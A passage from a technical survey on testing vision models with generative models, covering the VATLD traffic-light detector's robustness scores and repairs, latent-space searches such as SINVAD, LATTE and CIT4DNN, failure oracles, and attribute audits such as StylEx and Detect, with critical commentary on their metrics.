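Here D = 32 is the number of factors, λ = 2 is the limit, and std(zⱼ) is the standard deviation of factor j over the data. If the factors move by 0.5 standard deviations on average, the sum is 16 and the score is 16/64 = 0.25. If the search finds no change that makes the detector fail on a light, that light scores 1. A detector's robustness is the average score over all lights in a dataset.

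Quite different failures can have the same score of 0.25. Moving eight factors to the full limit of two standard deviations and leaving the other 24 unchanged also gives a total of 16 standard deviations. Moving just one factor by two standard deviations gives a score of only 0.03, although the light may look very different.

The drift matters because the formula adds absolute values. Suppose the detector fails after 100 steps in which darkness moved by one standard deviation and the other 31 factors only drifted. Together, those 31 factors contribute an average of 31 × 0.07 = 2.2 to the sum, more than twice as much as darkness. The score is 0.05, and about two thirds of it is sampling noise.

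The score is an upper bound on the smallest change that makes the detector fail, although the paper describes it as the smallest change itself. A straight line based on a single gradient estimate may not be the shortest path to a failure. The score can be used to rank regions of the map for inspection, as the experts did, but it would be unwise to publish it as a property of the detector.

### Three repairs

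The experts tried three ways of turning these findings into training data. For each, Gou and colleagues trained the existing detector further on the original photographs plus generated images, and repeated the training five times.

To fill the gaps, they took the training lights at the bright red end of factors 7 and 13 and those in the yellow range of factors 28 and 7. For each light, they made five new codes with values spread evenly over those ranges, decoded them and blended the results into the street photographs. This produced 475 bright red and 465 yellow lights, so each group came from fewer than a hundred originals.

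*Adding search results.* The researchers randomly split the images from the search, using 3,402 for testing and the other 3,401 for training and validation.

They deliberately added 1,242 more search results to those 3,401, starting from dark lights of unclear colour. They ran the search five times for each light. They kept factors 4 and 7, which stand for darkness and unclear colour, fixed along with three others chosen at random. Otherwise the search would have pushed everything towards the same dark, colourless image.

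The table below gives the average precision on the ordinary test photographs. The last column, which is not in the paper, weights each class by its number of test lights and again counts "off" as 0.

| Detector | Generated lights | Mean of classes | Green | Yellow | Red | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 | 0.478 | 0.752 | 0.560 | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Gaps filled | 940 | 0.493 | 0.748 | 0.582 | 0.643 | 0.680 |
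| Search results | 3,401 | 0.504 | 0.732 | 0.682 | 0.600 | 0.655 |
| Search results and dark lights | 4,643 | 0.518 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.599 | 0.647 |

The last repair gives the largest gain in AP averaged over the classes, 0.040, but the worst result when the classes are weighted by their number of lights, a drop of 0.017. The whole improvement comes from yellow, where AP rose by 0.198, while red stayed the same and green fell by 0.036. Yellow lights may well deserve more weight than their small number gives them, because a car that misses one can enter a junction too late. But the gain was measured on only ten seconds of yellow light, and the five training runs do not make it more certain because they were all tested on the same ten seconds.

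The most convincing gain, though smaller, came from adding bright red lights. This raised the AP for red from 0.599 to 0.643, with a standard deviation of only 0.009 across the five runs. The first repair was also partly meant to improve red, and the test set has over 5,000 red lights. For yellow, the same repair raised the AP by 0.022, but the standard deviation was 0.033, so it may have had no effect.

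Even the result for red needs to be checked on a new test set, because the experts found the gap by studying the test photographs and then measured the repair on those same photographs. Bosch asks users of the dataset to keep the test set out of training, and counts repeated evaluation of different versions of a method as a breach. The test photographs had less influence on the repair that added dark lights, since that idea came from the training photographs.

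The comparison also lacks a detector given the same further training without generated images, so some of the gains could come from the extra training alone.

### Resistance to the search

Gou and colleagues also ran the second and third repairs on the 3,402 search results that they had kept for testing.

| Detector | Mean of classes | Off | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0.368 | 0.165 | 0.603 | 0.178 | 0.527 |
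| Search results | 0.528 | 0.300 | 0.734 | 0.372 | 0.705 |
| Search results and dark lights | 0.564 | 0.349 | 0.741 | 0.440 | 0.724 |

The original detector still scores an AP of 0.368 on images chosen because it failed on them. This is possible because the search stops as soon as the confidence falls below 0.5, while AP also gives credit for less confident boxes. The photographs can also contain other, unaltered lights, which the detector may still find.

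The improvement is large and appears in every class, but it is less clear what the repaired detectors have learned. The training and test images come from the same decoder and the same street photographs, and two lights from one photograph can be split between training and testing. A detector could improve just by adapting to the decoder's blur. All the images were also made to fool the original detector. A fairer test would repeat the search on each repaired detector, using lights from photographs not used in the repair, and count how often the search succeeds.

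Gou and colleagues take the difference between the last two rows as evidence that the experts' insight helped. The gain of 0.036 is well beyond the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.007). However, the third repair used 37 per cent more generated lights than the second, which could also explain the gain. Adding 1,242 search results that started from randomly chosen lights would separate the two explanations. On the ordinary photographs, the difference of 0.014 is too close to the variation between runs (0.014 and 0.013) to support either explanation.

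### The people who judged the tool

Bosch's testers used VATLD on their own platform with detectors and data from production, though the paper reports only their comments on the public data. They said the visual summary was the most useful part, and they liked being able to target weak spots. They found some displays, such as the gradient maps, "overwhelming". They asked for a way to track quality across successive datasets and models, and to export findings.

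Two of the four experts contributed to the paper, and all four had helped shape the design. Their comments are good evidence that the tool fits the way one department works, but they can't show that someone new to the tool would find the same problems, or find them sooner than by looking through a random sample of missed lights. No one did the same task without the tool for comparison.

### From appearance to position

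VATLD's factors describe a cropped light, not its position in the photograph or its surroundings. Gou and colleagues left the wider scene for future work, and a Bosch team with some of the same members took it up a year later. He, Zou and colleagues (2021) present VASS in *Where Can We Help?*. This tool tests *semantic segmentation*, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. VASS focuses on objects that move or appear in unexpected places, and its two case studies cover pedestrians and cargo lost on the road.

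VASS keeps the sequence of summary, search and repair, but it replaces the appearance factors that VATLD varied with a learned description of an object's position, size and aspect ratio relative to the surrounding scene. The search varies this spatial information to find arrangements that the model handles badly. He et al. report that the findings improved the model in both case studies.

This change removes one of VATLD's difficulties. Testers needed several views and some guesswork to decide what factor 7 meant, but they can measure a labelled pedestrian's position and size directly. However, VASS has to place pedestrians where they could plausibly be, such as on the pavement rather than halfway up a building. The spatial properties that He and colleagues name don't include lighting, which caused so much trouble for the traffic-light detector.

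A later patent by Gou, Ren and colleagues (2023), *Visual Analytics System to Diagnose and Improve Deep Learning Model*, applies the spatial approach to movable objects in images from a car's camera. Bosch's patent *Visual analytics system to assess, understand, and improve deep neural networks*, filed in 2021 and granted in December 2025, covers the VATLD interface. It claims the map of tiles sorted by two visual features, with rows of bars along its axes, and extends the method from traffic-light detectors to other networks that process images.

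Faulty labels like those the experts found have since become a separate problem, because large models now label more images than anyone can check by hand. *VISTA* (2025) applies visual analysis to these model-generated labels for *open-vocabulary* segmentation, in which the classes can be any words instead of a fixed list. Because the labels themselves are being tested, a confident disagreement between model and label no longer shows which is wrong.

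## Searching a latent space for inputs that make a model fail

A dataset summary shows where a model fails on images already collected. To find failures on other images, a program has to make new ones and keep those that the model gets wrong. VATLD did this by shifting the latent code of a traffic light until the detector missed it. Other methods start from different codes, move them by different rules and count failures differently, so a high failure count alone does not mean that a search is good.

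### Codes instead of pixels

There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 levels per pixel, and nearly all of them look like static. A search that can change any pixel can also easily succeed by adding noise that changes the model's prediction but not what a person sees. *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) instead searches the codes of a VAE, so that every candidate image comes from a decoder trained to produce realistic images.

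*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) compared searching over pixels with searching over latent codes, using handwritten digits. Both searches used hill climbing, which makes a small random change and keeps it if the result is closer to a target. The target was a set level of "surprise", a measure of how unusual the classifier's internal activations are compared with those for training images. Both searches reached the target, but the pixel search produced noisy pictures, while the code search produced pictures that looked like ordinary digits.

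A search of the latent space can't find a model's failures in fog if the decoder can't generate foggy images. Kang and colleagues also warn that a VAE rarely generates faces from a group that is rare in its training data, so the search may miss failures on that group.

### Breeding images near a class boundary

SINVAD's main search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of codes and repeatedly combines the best ones. It starts from an image i₀ and runs as follows.

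1. Encode the image as E(i₀), a list of 400 numbers for a handwritten digit, and make a population of codes by adding random noise to this list.
2. Decode each code and run the classifier on the result.
3. Give the code an infinite cost if the predicted class has not changed. Otherwise, the cost is its distance from E(i₀).
4. Join the first part of one low-cost code to the rest of another, add a little noise, and set some of the changed numbers back to their original values.
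5. Return to step 2 with the new codes.

The search needs only the classifier's predictions. It favours the smallest change that gives a different predicted class, so the inputs it finds lie close to the boundary between two classes. For 10,000 generated digits, the classifier's two highest class probabilities differed by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.996 for real test digits.

Kang and colleagues then took 100 digits and 100 letters and altered each with SINVAD and with two pixel attacks. They asked roughly 300 people per dataset how much each original and altered image resembled the original class and the new one. SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four for 55 per cent of the digits and 58 per cent of the letters. They take this as evidence that the search stays among realistic images, because a pixel attack can fool the classifier without confusing people. The confusion is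 also a drawback for testing, because if people cannot tell whether an image shows a 7 or a 9, a change in the classifier's answer is not clearly an error.

The search is more convincing as a way to find pairs of classes that a classifier confuses. To test this, Kang and colleagues mixed up some of the training labels of two classes and counted how many of 1,000 searches turned one class into the other. With up to 10 per cent of labels mixed, the correlation between this success rate and the amount of mixing was 0.88 on digits and 0.83 on small ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.53 and 0.45 for the ordinary test error. Above 20 per cent, the test error did about as well. However, they measured the rise in success rate from a classifier trained on clean labels, which a tester with a suspect dataset would not have. The tester can still compare pairs of classes within one classifier.

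### Following the gradient, then clustering

Random changes are slow if most of them make no difference. A program with access to the classifier's internals can calculate which change to the latent code raises the classification error fastest. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on photographs of German traffic signs.

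They used a *conditional* VAE, whose decoder receives the class label separately from the code. The 16 factors therefore only need to describe what varies within a class, such as brightness, blur and size. For each test, the program picks a class and draws every factor at random between −1 and 1. It then takes 20 steps, each moving every factor by 0.05 in the direction that increases the error. No factor may end more than 0.5 from where it started. The test fails if the classifier doesn't return the class given to the decoder.

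| Model under test | Failures, random codes | Failures, gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary network | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| Digits, SpinalNet | 0.3% | 23.9% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary network | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer | 1.7% | 44.2% |

Both columns are percentages of finished images, but the search runs the classifier 21 times per image. Per 100 runs of the ordinary traffic-sign network, random codes give 7.8 failures and the search gives 3.6. For both digit networks, the search still finds about three times as many failures per run as random codes do. The extra runs hardly matter here, since 86,000 images took seven minutes, but they would for a slow detector.

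The search succeeded on 2.6 per cent of "no entry" signs and 99.9 per cent of "bicycles crossing" signs. Speth and colleagues note that signs with few training images tended to fail more often, and "bicycles crossing" had only 270. But the decoder also learned this sign from those 270 images, so it may draw it badly. Speth and colleagues did not ask people whether the generated signs were still recognisable.

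The program then clusters the codes of images that the classifier gets badly wrong. It uses HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves out isolated ones. A tester can then decode the centre of each cluster and look at the resulting image.

To check whether such clusters reveal a real fault, Speth and colleagues planted one. They took the 10 per cent of training images with the brightest borders and mislabelled them with a probability that rose with brightness. They then retrained the classifier, searched for failures on the "no passing" sign and compared the resulting clusters with a reference code, the average of random codes that decode to bright borders. One cluster of 385 images differed from the reference by at most 0.41 on any factor, while each of the original classifier's three clusters differed by more than 1.09 on at least one factor. The centre of the matching cluster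 decoded to a sign with bright surroundings, which a tester could recognise without a reference code.

The test was favourable because they deliberately chose a fault that the autoencoder could represent. With a stronger version of the fault, about 1,200 of 2,000 generated images had bright borders, but so did about 1,000 of 2,000 random ones. The method also needs a VAE that can reproduce the data. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, every reconstruction was blurred, so they could not test a classifier.

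### Moving towards another class

Another way to find a boundary starts with one image on each side of it. Mimicry (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, 2025) mixes the codes of images from two classes and adjusts the mixture until the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal scores. In the simplest mixture of codes a and b, (1 − t)a + tb, the program only has to find t. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) describe Mimicry's search as a repeated optimisation with several goals, which is slow because each candidate needs many runs of the model.

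Their own method, LATTE, takes a single short step instead. It encodes a *seed* image and an *anchor*, a random image from another class, and moves the seed's code 30 per cent of the way to the anchor's:

z′ = z + 0.3(a − z).

Moving 30 per cent of the way from the seed to the anchor changes a number in the code from 1 to 0.4 if the anchor's value is −1. LATTE uses a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder whose code is made up of entries from a learned list of 512 vectors. Before decoding, it replaces each part of z′ with the nearest entry. Some parts return to their original entry and others switch to a different one, so the visible change may not correspond to a 30 per cent step.

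Duan and colleagues tested ten models on five datasets, with two ways of counting failures. The first counts every change from the model's prediction for the seed. For this comparison they used six of the models and 100 correctly classified seeds. These are the average numbers of failures in ten runs:

| Model and images | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, digits | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
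| LeNet-5, digits | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE was also the fastest. For ResNet50 it took 51 seconds, compared with 72 for SINVAD and 198 for Mimicry. LATTE found at least one failure for every seed, while SINVAD did so for 29 to 44 per cent of seeds.

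The ranking of the methods is clearer than their failure rates. The paper gives the budget both as 10,000 images for each seed and as 10,000 in total, so 2,982 failures could mean a rate of 30 per cent or 0.3 per cent. It also reports 2,875 failures for LeNet-5 in one experiment and over 4,300 in another with the same step size. Some of LATTE's lead may come from its generator, because each method used its own and the VQ-VAE produced more realistic images than an ordinary VAE in a separate test.

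The step size largely determines what the search finds. As the step grew from 10 to 50 per cent of the way from the seed to the anchor, the number of failures rose until the step reached 30 or 40 per cent and then levelled off, but the images kept moving away from the seed. Beyond 50 per cent, they increasingly resembled the anchor, so a classifier that assigns them the anchor's class is probably right. An earlier study by the same lead author, *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, 2025), reports that retraining on such in-between images can improve accuracy.

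### Covering combinations of factors

All the methods above concentrate on places where failures are likely. A tester may instead want to know that no region has gone untested. With ten factors at three levels each (low, medium and high), there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Software testers often settle for *pairwise* coverage, in which every pair of levels of every two factors appears in at least one test. Two factors have 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of levels and one test contains only one of them, so at least nine tests are necessary. For four factors, nine are enough:

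| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | low | low | low | med. | med. | med. | high | high | high |
| Factor 2 | low | med. | high | low | med. | high | low | med. | high |
| Factor 3 | low | med. | high | med. | high | low | high | low | med. |
| Factor 4 | low | med. | high | high | low | med. | med. | high | low |

Any two rows contain all nine pairs. Ten factors need more than nine tests, but still far fewer than 59,049.

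*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa) used this idea to measure how much of a latent space a set of tests covers. CIT4DNN, from *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024), generates the tests. It divides each factor of a VAE into intervals of equal probability and lists tests that cover all combinations of intervals for a chosen number of factors. For each test, it picks a random code within the intervals and decodes it. It has no seed image to provide a correct label, so it counts a failure when two models trained on the same data disagree.

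*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) gives detailed figures for handwritten digits. The VAE had nine useful factors, each divided into 20 intervals, which makes 512 billion combinations. Covering every combination of intervals for any three factors takes at least 20³ = 8,000 tests, and CIT4DNN used 14,658.

CIT4DNN can also restrict the tests to rare images. In a VAE the factors are roughly standard normal, so a code's distance from the centre shows how unusual it is, and the program can require every code to lie within a chosen range of distances. In an hour, random sampling drew 1.5 billion codes for digits and covered 88 per cent of the combinations in the outermost range. CIT4DNN covered all of them with about 16,000 codes in 74 seconds.

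The next table shows how often the two models disagreed. The last column, which is not in the thesis, is the sum of their error rates on real test images. Two models can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate on those images can't be higher than this sum.

| Images | Ordinary codes | Rarest codes | Most possible on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5.2% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
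| Clothes | 24.4% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| House numbers | 18.6% | 24.6% | 8.3% |

Dola concludes that failures become more common as images become rarer, although the failure rate for steering in a driving simulator was 6.0 per cent in both ranges. However, even ordinary codes caused more disagreement than real images could. This may be because the combinations are harder than those in the test set, or because the decoder's pictures are harder to recognise. Dola measured realism only for the ordinary codes, and Speth and colleagues found that codes far from the centre can decode into unrealistic images. The decoder may therefore cause part of the rise in failures for rare digits.

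Covering the factors covers the attributes only if the factors are disentangled. Suppose a scene's brightness depends on factors 1 and 2, and the scene is dark only if both are low. Suppose a lamp's hue depends on factors 3 and 4, and the lamp is red only if both are low. A dark scene with a red lamp then requires all four factors to be low at once. A test suite may not include such a scene even if its pairwise or three-way coverage is 100 per cent. If brightness and hue each had their own factor, pairwise coverage would guarantee that the tests include one.

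For digits, covering more factor combinations produced more variety that people can describe. Dola measured brightness, slant and a property of the pen strokes called moves, and found more combinations of these as CIT4DNN went from covering single factors to pairs and then triples. No comparable measurement exists for street scenes.

Duan and colleagues also compared the methods using CIT4DNN's rule for failures. Among 10,000 generated house numbers, LATTE found 4,991 disagreements, CIT4DNN 2,463 and SINVAD 738. LATTE searches for images between two classes, where models are most likely to disagree, whereas most of CIT4DNN's tests lie elsewhere. The ranking can also change with how long each method runs. When Dola ran SINVAD for five hours, it found 842 disagreements on digits, more than the 671 from one pass of CIT4DNN. A second pass brought CIT4DNN's total to 1,339 and still took less than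 a minute.

### Changed prediction or disagreement

The two rules for counting failures give wrong results in different cases. Suppose the seed is a clear 4 that the model under test classifies correctly, and the search then alters it.

| The new image shows | Model under test | Second model | Changed prediction | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 4 | 9 | 4 | correct failure | correct failure |
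| a 4 | 9 | 9 | correct failure | missed |
| a 4 | 4 | 9 | correct pass | false alarm |
| a 9 | 9 | 9 | false alarm | correct pass |
| a 9 | 4 | 4 | missed | missed |
| something in between | 9 | 4 | no correct answer | no correct answer |

*Changed prediction* indicates an error only if the correct answer stays the same, which it may not when the search moves an image towards another class. Duan and colleagues call such changes a sign of unstable decisions and do not claim that each one is an error. They also used the features of DINOv2, a large vision network, to measure how far the images had moved from their seeds. LATTE's images had moved less than those of SINVAD or Mimicry, but a small distance does not prove that the correct label stayed the same, since closing the top of a 4 alters few pixels and makes it a 9.

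The decoder can also change a model's prediction before the search alters the latent code. Kang and colleagues ran a classifier for ten ImageNet classes on real photographs and on copies of them made by two VAEs. Accuracy was 67.4 per cent on the photographs, 59.5 per cent on copies from a large VAE and 32.6 per cent on copies from a simple one.

Checking whether two models disagree requires no seed or label, but it misses mistakes that both models make. Two models trained on the same photographs can easily learn the same shortcut. If both rely on the background to recognise a traffic light, they will fail together on an unusual background, and the oracle will not flag the image. Disagreement is therefore a poor choice for finding spurious attributes, though using a second model trained on different data would help.

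When the outputs are numbers, someone also has to decide how large a disagreement counts as a failure. Dola counted a steering failure only if one model steered left and the other right, and their outputs differed by more than 5 per cent of the range. If both models steered right, one by 1 degree and the other by 20, that would not count as a failure.

A third option is to treat the label given to a conditional decoder as the correct one. This catches mistakes that two models share, but the label is wrong whenever the decoder draws a different or unrecognisable sign. With any of these rules, a person has to check a sample of the reported failures, as a later section describes.

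### Which factors separate failures from passes

Like VATLD's search, most of these searches change many factors at once, which makes it hard to tell which attribute caused a failure. LATTE moves the whole code towards the anchor. The gradient search of Speth and colleagues uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step changes factors by the same amount, even those that barely affect the outcome. CIT4DNN has no original image to compare the failing image with.

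Comparing many failing images with many passing ones can narrow down which factors may be causing the failures. VATLD does this by ranking factors by mutual information, but comparing averages is simpler. Suppose a search has produced 400 failures and 1,600 passes. Factor 3 averages 1.5 in the failures and 0.3 in the passes, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups, so the averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart. Factor 9 averages 0.4 in the failures and 0.3 in the passes, only about 0.1 standard deviations apart, so factor 3 is the one to examine. The passes must come from the same search as the failures, because the search may raise factor 9 in every image, whether or not that affects the model.

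Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, combined such a comparison with gradients. They trained StyleGAN2 on handwritten digits, half of them blurred and noisy, and scored each style channel sⱼ by the average of

∂C_y(G(s)) / ∂sⱼ

over many generated images. Here G(s) is the image and C_y is the classifier's output for the true class y. A channel with a large score changes the confidence in the correct answer most per unit. They then drew histograms of the channel values for correctly and wrongly classified images. For the three highest-ranked channels the two histograms were visibly different, and for three random channels they were not.

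Averaging over all images can hide a channel that matters. If turning a digit clockwise lowers the confidence for half the images and raises it equally for the other half, the channel scores zero. Averaging within each class, which Le Coz and colleagues also did, helps if the effect has the same direction throughout a class. The score also depends on the channel's scale, so multiplying it by the channel's standard deviation before ranking is safer.

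A difference between histograms shows only a correlation, as do the error rates for dark images in the foliage example. Le Coz and colleagues therefore took the average image of a class and changed one of the top ten channels at a time until the classifier's confidence fell to 0.5. Three channels mainly added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. Standard sets of blur and noise filters don't include changes of shape.

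The test worked less well for some digits. A 4 became noisy or deformed, and the classifier's falling confidence may reflect a real weakness. A 3 began to turn into an 8, a 1 or a 5 even though only one channel had changed, so the drop in confidence was at least partly justified.

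## Changing one attribute at a time to see what a model relies on

In the invented traffic-light example, the detector failed on 30 per cent of the bright images with foliage behind the light and on 1.1 per cent of those with sky behind it. The background could explain this gap, but so could smaller lamps on tree-lined roads. To test whether the background is responsible, the tester can change only the background.

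Suppose the tester encodes 200 bright photographs of lights in front of sky and redraws each twice, once with sky and once with foliage. The detector misses 2 lights in the sky versions and 50 in the foliage versions. Changing the background from sky to foliage therefore raises the failure rate by 24 points, which is most of the 29-point gap in the dataset. If the detector had missed only 10 lights in the foliage versions, the rise would be 4 points, and something else about roads with trees would have to explain the rest of the gap.

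In symbols, the response of a model M to factor j is

Δⱼ = M(G(z with zⱼ = b)) − M(G(z with zⱼ = a)),

where G is the generator, z the code, and a and b the old and new values of the factor. Both images come from the generator, so its blur affects them about equally and largely cancels out. The average of Δⱼ over many images measures the effect of the factor. It measures the effect of the attribute in the factor's name only if the factor changes nothing else that the model reacts to.

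### An influence audit from 2019

*Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) studies how much a model depends on a property that is not among its inputs. A model that predicts income, for example, may not receive a person's sex but can infer it from other inputs. The paper calls this *indirect influence*. Any influence of brightness or shape on an image classifier is indirect, because the classifier receives only pixels.

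For each property p, the audit trains three networks. An encoder turns the input x into a code x′ that should contain everything except p. A decoder rebuilds the input from x′ and p. A third network tries to predict p from x′ alone, and the encoder's loss falls when this prediction p̂ is wrong:

MSE(x, x̂) − β MSE(p, p̂).

MSE is the mean squared error, x̂ is the rebuilt input and β is a weight. After training, the auditor can change p while keeping x′ fixed, decode the result and run the model on it.

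Marx and colleagues measure the response with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint effect among its causes. Suppose a detector's confidence is 0.9 for a bright light in front of sky, 0.8 if the scene is dark or has foliage but not both, and 0.3 if it is dark and has foliage. Darkness lowers the confidence by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes after foliage, so its Shapley value is the average, a loss of 0.3. Foliage also gets 0.3, and the two add up to the total loss of 0.6. In the audit, every property has its own encoder and decoder, so the values don't add up like this, but they can still rank the properties.

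The image test used dSprites, a set of images of flat shapes, reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. A classifier recognised hearts with 97 per cent accuracy, so its output should depend on shape and hardly at all on position, scale or rotation. The audit found that shape had the most influence and the other attributes almost none. However, the influence values for shape were small, and Marx and colleagues acknowledge that the audit had difficulty measuring how much shape affected the output.

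They propose three error measures for judging such a result:

- the *reconstruction error*, x − x̂;
- the *prediction error*, M(x) − M(x̂), which shows whether the model treats the copy like the original;
- the *disentanglement error*, the mean of (p − p̂)² divided by the variance of p.

The disentanglement error is about 1 if the code reveals nothing about p. If p is brightness, with a variance of 4, and the third network's mean squared error is 1, the disentanglement error is 0.25, and the code still accounts for three quarters of the variance in brightness. The decoder can then take brightness from the code instead of from p. Changing p would barely change the image, so the audit would underestimate how much the model relies on brightness.

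Decoding errors can also make a variable appear to influence a model when it doesn't. In a test with a model that adds x and y, hand-built codes correctly gave random noise variables no influence, but trained codes gave them some influence in certain cases, where prediction errors were high. Prediction errors were also high on dSprites, even though reconstruction errors were mostly low, which is another reason to run the model on unchanged copies first.

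### StylEx and its attribute search

An audit needs a list of properties to test. *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) introduces StylEx, which finds these properties by searching the style channels of a StyleGAN2 generator. A generator trained without the classifier may leave out details that matter to the classifier. When Lang and colleagues trained one this way on retinal photographs, it produced only healthy eyes, so editing its images could not show which features the classifier treats as signs of disease.

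StylEx therefore includes the classifier C in training. An encoder E turns the image x into a code, the program appends the classifier's output C(x), and the generator draws a copy x′. Besides the usual GAN terms, the loss contains

|x′ − x| + LPIPS(x′, x) + |E(x′) − E(x)| + KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)),

with some weights omitted. LPIPS is a measure of visual difference based on the features of a trained network. The last term penalises the generator if the classifier gives the copy a different answer from the original.

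The search, called AttFind, then looks for channels that push images towards a class y:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to y.
2. In every image, move each style channel up and down by a fixed amount. Record the change in the *logit* for y, which is the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability.
3. Average the changes over the images. Discard a channel if moving it up and moving it down both raise the logit.
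4. Keep the channel and direction with the largest average rise, and remove the images in which this rise exceeded a threshold.
5. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

Because of step 4, the list includes channels that matter for only some of the images. Without that step, the top ten channels could all act on the same faces.

Lang and colleagues tested the search by changing up to ten channels in each of 1,000 images. The table shows how often this changed the predicted class. The first column of results is for Wu and colleagues' channel ranking, and the second is for AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier.

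| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' ranking | AttFind, ordinary generator | Full StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

For faces, almost all of the gain comes from the search, but for leaves and retinas, where the signs of disease are small, the generator also has to learn from the classifier. Turning 94 per cent of the cats into dogs, or the reverse, took 40 channels. These figures measure the combined effect of several channels, so a high figure does not mean that any one channel has a large effect.

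### Whether people recognise the channels

In the first part of the user study, participants saw two animations of one channel and chose which of two other animations showed the same channel. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Participants were right 92 to 98 per cent of the time for the StylEx channels, depending on the classifier, and 65 to 91 per cent of the time for the channels ranked by Wu and colleagues. Other participants described each change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top channel of the age classifier, and for all but one of the StylEx channels the descriptions had a word in common.

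A channel can be easy to recognise and still have little influence on the predicted class. For leaves, participants identified the two methods' channels about equally well (91 and 92 per cent), but ten of the channels ranked by Wu and colleagues changed the predicted class in only 14.6 per cent of images.

People can also name a change correctly while the classifier responds to something else. StylEx trains its generator to keep whatever affects the classifier, which could include a faint texture that nobody notices. A channel that adds glasses might also add this texture. One way to check is to add glasses with a different tool, such as a text-guided image editor, and see whether the classifier responds the same way.

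Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, repeated both parts of the study with 30 people each and got nearly the same scores, 94 and 98 per cent for the two face classifiers. Using the published weights, they also found the same top channels for age, although the classifier gave one face a probability of 39 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in the original paper. They could not check whether training with the classifier helps. The original training had taken about a week on eight graphics processors, and their own training runs on small images of digits did not always converge.

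A second replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, had 54 participants and broadly supported the original claims using lower-resolution models. It found that the Fréchet inception distance rose as more channels were changed, meaning the images became less like real ones. This is a reason to distrust flips that need many channels.

### How Detect defines a spurious feature

StylEx finds what a classifier responds to, but a person still has to decide whether it should. Chen and colleagues automated this decision in Detect, which they released as a preprint in January 2026. Let φ be a feature, in practice a single style channel, and let x and x′ be two images that differ only in φ. Then φ is

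- *task-relevant* if at least one such pair has two different correct labels;
- *task-irrelevant* if the correct label is the same in every such pair;
- *spurious* if it is task-irrelevant and at least one pair has |F_t(x′) − F_t(x)| > τ, where F_t is the logit for the target class t and τ is a threshold.

For a classifier that detects glasses, a channel that adds glasses is relevant and one that raises the eyebrows is irrelevant. The eyebrow channel is spurious if it changes the logit by more than τ. By these definitions, every channel is either relevant or irrelevant. A single counterexample makes a channel relevant, so no finite set of images can prove that it is irrelevant.

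Detect has two oracles. The *confidence oracle* is for irrelevant channels and flags any large change in the logit. The *misclassification oracle* is for relevant channels, where a change in the output is often correct. It searches for the point where the predicted class changes, so one can check whether the correct label changes there too.

In the main experiment, the threshold τ was 40 per cent of the original logit. A fall in the logit from 10 to 6 reaches this threshold, but lowers the probability of glasses only from 99.995 to 99.75 per cent. A fall from 0.5 to 0.3 also reaches it, and lowers the probability from 62 to 57 per cent. The classifier's answer is correct in both cases. With many classes, all the logits can fall by the same amount, which leaves every probability unchanged, and the oracle would still flag the image. A flagged channel is therefore evidence that the model responds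 to something, but the tester has to check separately whether that response ever causes an error.

### From 9,088 channels to a test image

For each random seed, Detect runs as follows.

1. *Generate.* StyleGAN2 draws an image, and the model under test gives its logit y for the target class.
2. *Screen.* The program estimates the sensitivity α of the logit to each of the 9,088 channels. It keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each early or middle layer and the 5 most sensitive in each of the last layers.
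3. *Perturb.* It moves one channel at a time by a fixed step of 10, in the direction that should lower the model's confidence. For a yes-or-no classifier the step is −10 · sign(α) · sign(y).
4. *Select.* If the confidence oracle flags the new image, the channel counts as *influential*.
5. *Judge relevance.* A vision-language model receives the original image, the changed image and a mask of the differences, and answers whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. A majority vote over several images should then give the channel one label.
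6. *Approach the boundary.* If moving a relevant channel changes the predicted class, hill climbing adjusts the step to find the smallest one that still does so.
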